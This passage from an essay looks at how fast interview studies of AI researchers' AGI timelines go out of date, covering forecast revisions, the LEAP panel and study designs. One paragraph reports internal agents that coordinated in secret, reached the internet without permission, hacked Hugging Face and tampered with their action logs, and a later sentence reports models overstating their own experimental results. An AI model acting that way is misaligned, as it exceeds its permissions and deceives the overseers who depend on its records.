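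Ngo predicted that AI would publish theoretical physics papers before it could work alone for a month. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) around September 2027, and readers can then check whether the papers came first.

### How fast the forecasts themselves move

Field asked participants how their views compared with *AI 2027*. Later forecasts by that scenario's authors show how far a shared reference point can move. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had changed his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, about a year and a half earlier, in the space of three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed and they felt somewhat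 more confident in them.

Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply changed their forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, they all expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The main cause of the change was an assessment of Anthropic by METR, which estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. The group took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. (If 80% of a doubling comes from AI, the multiplier is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

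A single report moved Lifland and colleagues' forecast further than the previous three months of evidence had. That change may have been justified, but METR says that much of the evidence it saw could plausibly be interpreted in several ways and that its own researchers were very uncertain how to combine it. Lifland and colleagues also couldn't see the redacted parts, and their different methods gave dates ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

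In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, which they later revised to about 75%. By November they thought the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. These figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. But someone interviewed in both March and November 2026 could fairly have called *AI 2027* too fast the first time and too slow the second.

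Quick revisions can overshoot too. In early 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. A month later Opus 4.6 came out, and she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to her original guess. METR had changed its tasks, so this doesn't prove that she was right the first time, but it does show the risk of declaring a forecast failed after one new model. Greenblatt had earlier been surprised in the opposite direction. He had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but the actual horizons were far shorter.

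Larger groups of experts give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed experts repeatedly since June 2025. In its eighth wave, described in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050. LEAP defines AGI strictly, as a system that is on sale, affordable to run, and better than nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It asked respondents when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which may be later than when a respondent would say so. The 2023 AI Impacts survey that McLean cited had a median of 2047 for a different definition.

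LEAP's other results did change. Its superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, also predict how important a technology AI will turn out to be. Their most common answer went from "technology of the decade" in the first wave, chosen by 38%, to "technology of the century" by the eighth, chosen by 43%.

The forecasts of LEAP's experts and the AI Futures Project differ by more than 20 years, even allowing for some difference in what they were forecasting. No group's forecast moved nearly that far in 2026. So for an interview study that reports when researchers expect AGI, who was interviewed may matter more than how long ago the interviews took place.

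Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts of scores on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate a year later. The forecasters tended to expect human-level AI by 2040 and to worry about it. Their success at predicting scores on familiar tests one year ahead is weak evidence that they are right about 2040.

### What ages quickly and what lasts

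Predicted dates and judgements of what AI can do should age fastest, since any new model can prove them wrong. The reasons people give, the ways they argue and their employers' incentives may last longer. The interviews from 2022, 2023–2024 and 2025 allow a rough test of this. Because the three projects interviewed different people, a view that appears in all three is more informative than one that appears in only one.

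Judgements about AI capabilities went out of date, as expected. Gates's participants were thinking of GPT-3. Two years later Ngo described models that could solve a five-minute maths puzzle, and 18 months after that Field's participants talked about tasks that take one to two hours. None of these descriptions was still accurate a year after the interview.

The sceptics' reasons lasted better. In 2022 they told Gates that they couldn't see how current methods would lead to AGI, and some of McLean's participants and several of Field's academics later had similar doubts. People were still raising this objection three and a half years later, though "current methods" had gone from GPT-3 to GPT-5. It may have lasted because it is correct or because it is too vague for any new model to refute. Gleave's argument about data is more useful because it points to a specific shortage that anyone can watch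 for.

Other reasons are now less convincing. In 2022 many of Gates's participants expected testing or human oversight to catch dangerous behaviour before it did any harm. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents set up a shared message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Somebody could still reply that people found out what the agents had done. But anyone who gives the same answer today has to explain why the next test will be safer, which wasn't necessary in 2022.

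Findings about incentives seem to stay current the longest. Four of McLean's participants mentioned recklessness or lack of care at AI companies as part of how a catastrophe might happen. In 12 of Field's transcripts, participants expected labs to hold back anything that could help their competitors catch up. Anthropic gave almost exactly that reason for its redactions in 2026, saying they were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The details can still change. The startup founder told Field that labs had to keep raising money from investors, but that was before Anthropic sold shares to the public, which brings a wider set of shareholders to satisfy.

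Findings about norms of argument can go out of date within a year. In 2025, Field heard about an academic taboo on discussing an intelligence explosion. The taboo had weakened by 2026, when a leading machine-learning conference held a workshop on the subject.

These norms probably changed so fast because they depended on what AI could do. Researchers can easily laugh at a colleague who worries about AI doing research when AI can't write a working program, but not so easily when it writes most of the code at leading labs. A competitor's wish to catch up doesn't depend on the latest model in the same way. Investigators could therefore ask whether a better model would change each finding, and give an expiry date to the findings it would change.

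### Ways to keep findings current

The simplest remedy is to interview the same people again. Field's 25 interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each, so a second round would take about 21 hours of participants' time, and arranging, transcribing and coding the interviews would take much longer. If 80% of participants returned each time, only about ten of the 25 would be left after four repeat rounds, probably those who most enjoy talking about AI. Investigators must also keep a record of who said what, which makes it harder to promise anonymity.

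A standing panel takes less time per question. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, so answering all eight waves would take about six hours. In the first three waves, they wrote more than 460,000 words to explain their answers, which would take about 30 hours to read at 250 words a minute. These explanations provide some of what an interview would, but nobody can ask follow-up questions as the experts answer.

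Panels also have to keep the same wording from wave to wave, even when it is awkward. LEAP asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. The institute's report first presented the average answer, 23%, as if it were the probability of rapid progress. A critic pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected the report, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*. Rewording the question would have made it clearer but prevented comparison with earlier waves.

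Archived transcripts let later researchers use old interviews to answer new questions. Eighty-three of Gates's 97 participants agreed to share theirs in anonymised form, and Field used some of them three years later to write survey questions. Nobody will be able to reuse the 2025 interviews once Field has deleted the transcripts as promised. However, lab staff may say less, or refuse to be interviewed at all, if their transcripts will be archived.

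Publishing faster is easy but leads to more mistakes. Lifland and colleagues published their new forecast five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Field's paper took about six months and still gives two different figures for how many participants expected labs to keep their best models internal. A sensible compromise would be to publish the interview dates, the questions and a simple count of the answers within a month, and the full analysis later. Readers could then see what researchers thought while the findings were still current.

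AI systems could conduct the interviews. One researcher needed about two months to interview 25 people, whereas an AI could interview everyone who agreed in the same afternoon and ask each of them follow-up questions. The interviewer's time would no longer be a limit, but participants' reluctance still would be, since lab employees might hesitate to describe their doubts to a model made by their employer or a rival. People would also need to check the transcripts. Owen and Bye found that AI models overstated the results of their own experiments, and models might do the same when they summarise what participants said.

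If a project used GPT-5 to interview researchers in 2025 and GPT-6 in 2026, the interviewer would have changed as well as the technology being discussed. A better model might ask sharper questions and draw out doubts that participants had held all along, which would look like a change of opinion. Talking to it might also persuade them that AGI is close. Investigators could keep using the old model, but by the second year participants might find it so clumsy that they stopped taking the interview seriously.

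A mixed design would avoid some of these problems. For example, an investigator could send 50 researchers the same ten-minute questionnaire every three months and have a person interview each of them for 50 minutes once a year. Each participant would spend an hour and a half a year on the study, for a total of 75 hours. The questionnaires would detect changes in predicted dates and capability judgements within about one doubling of the time horizon, and the yearly interviews would record the reasons, which change more slowly.
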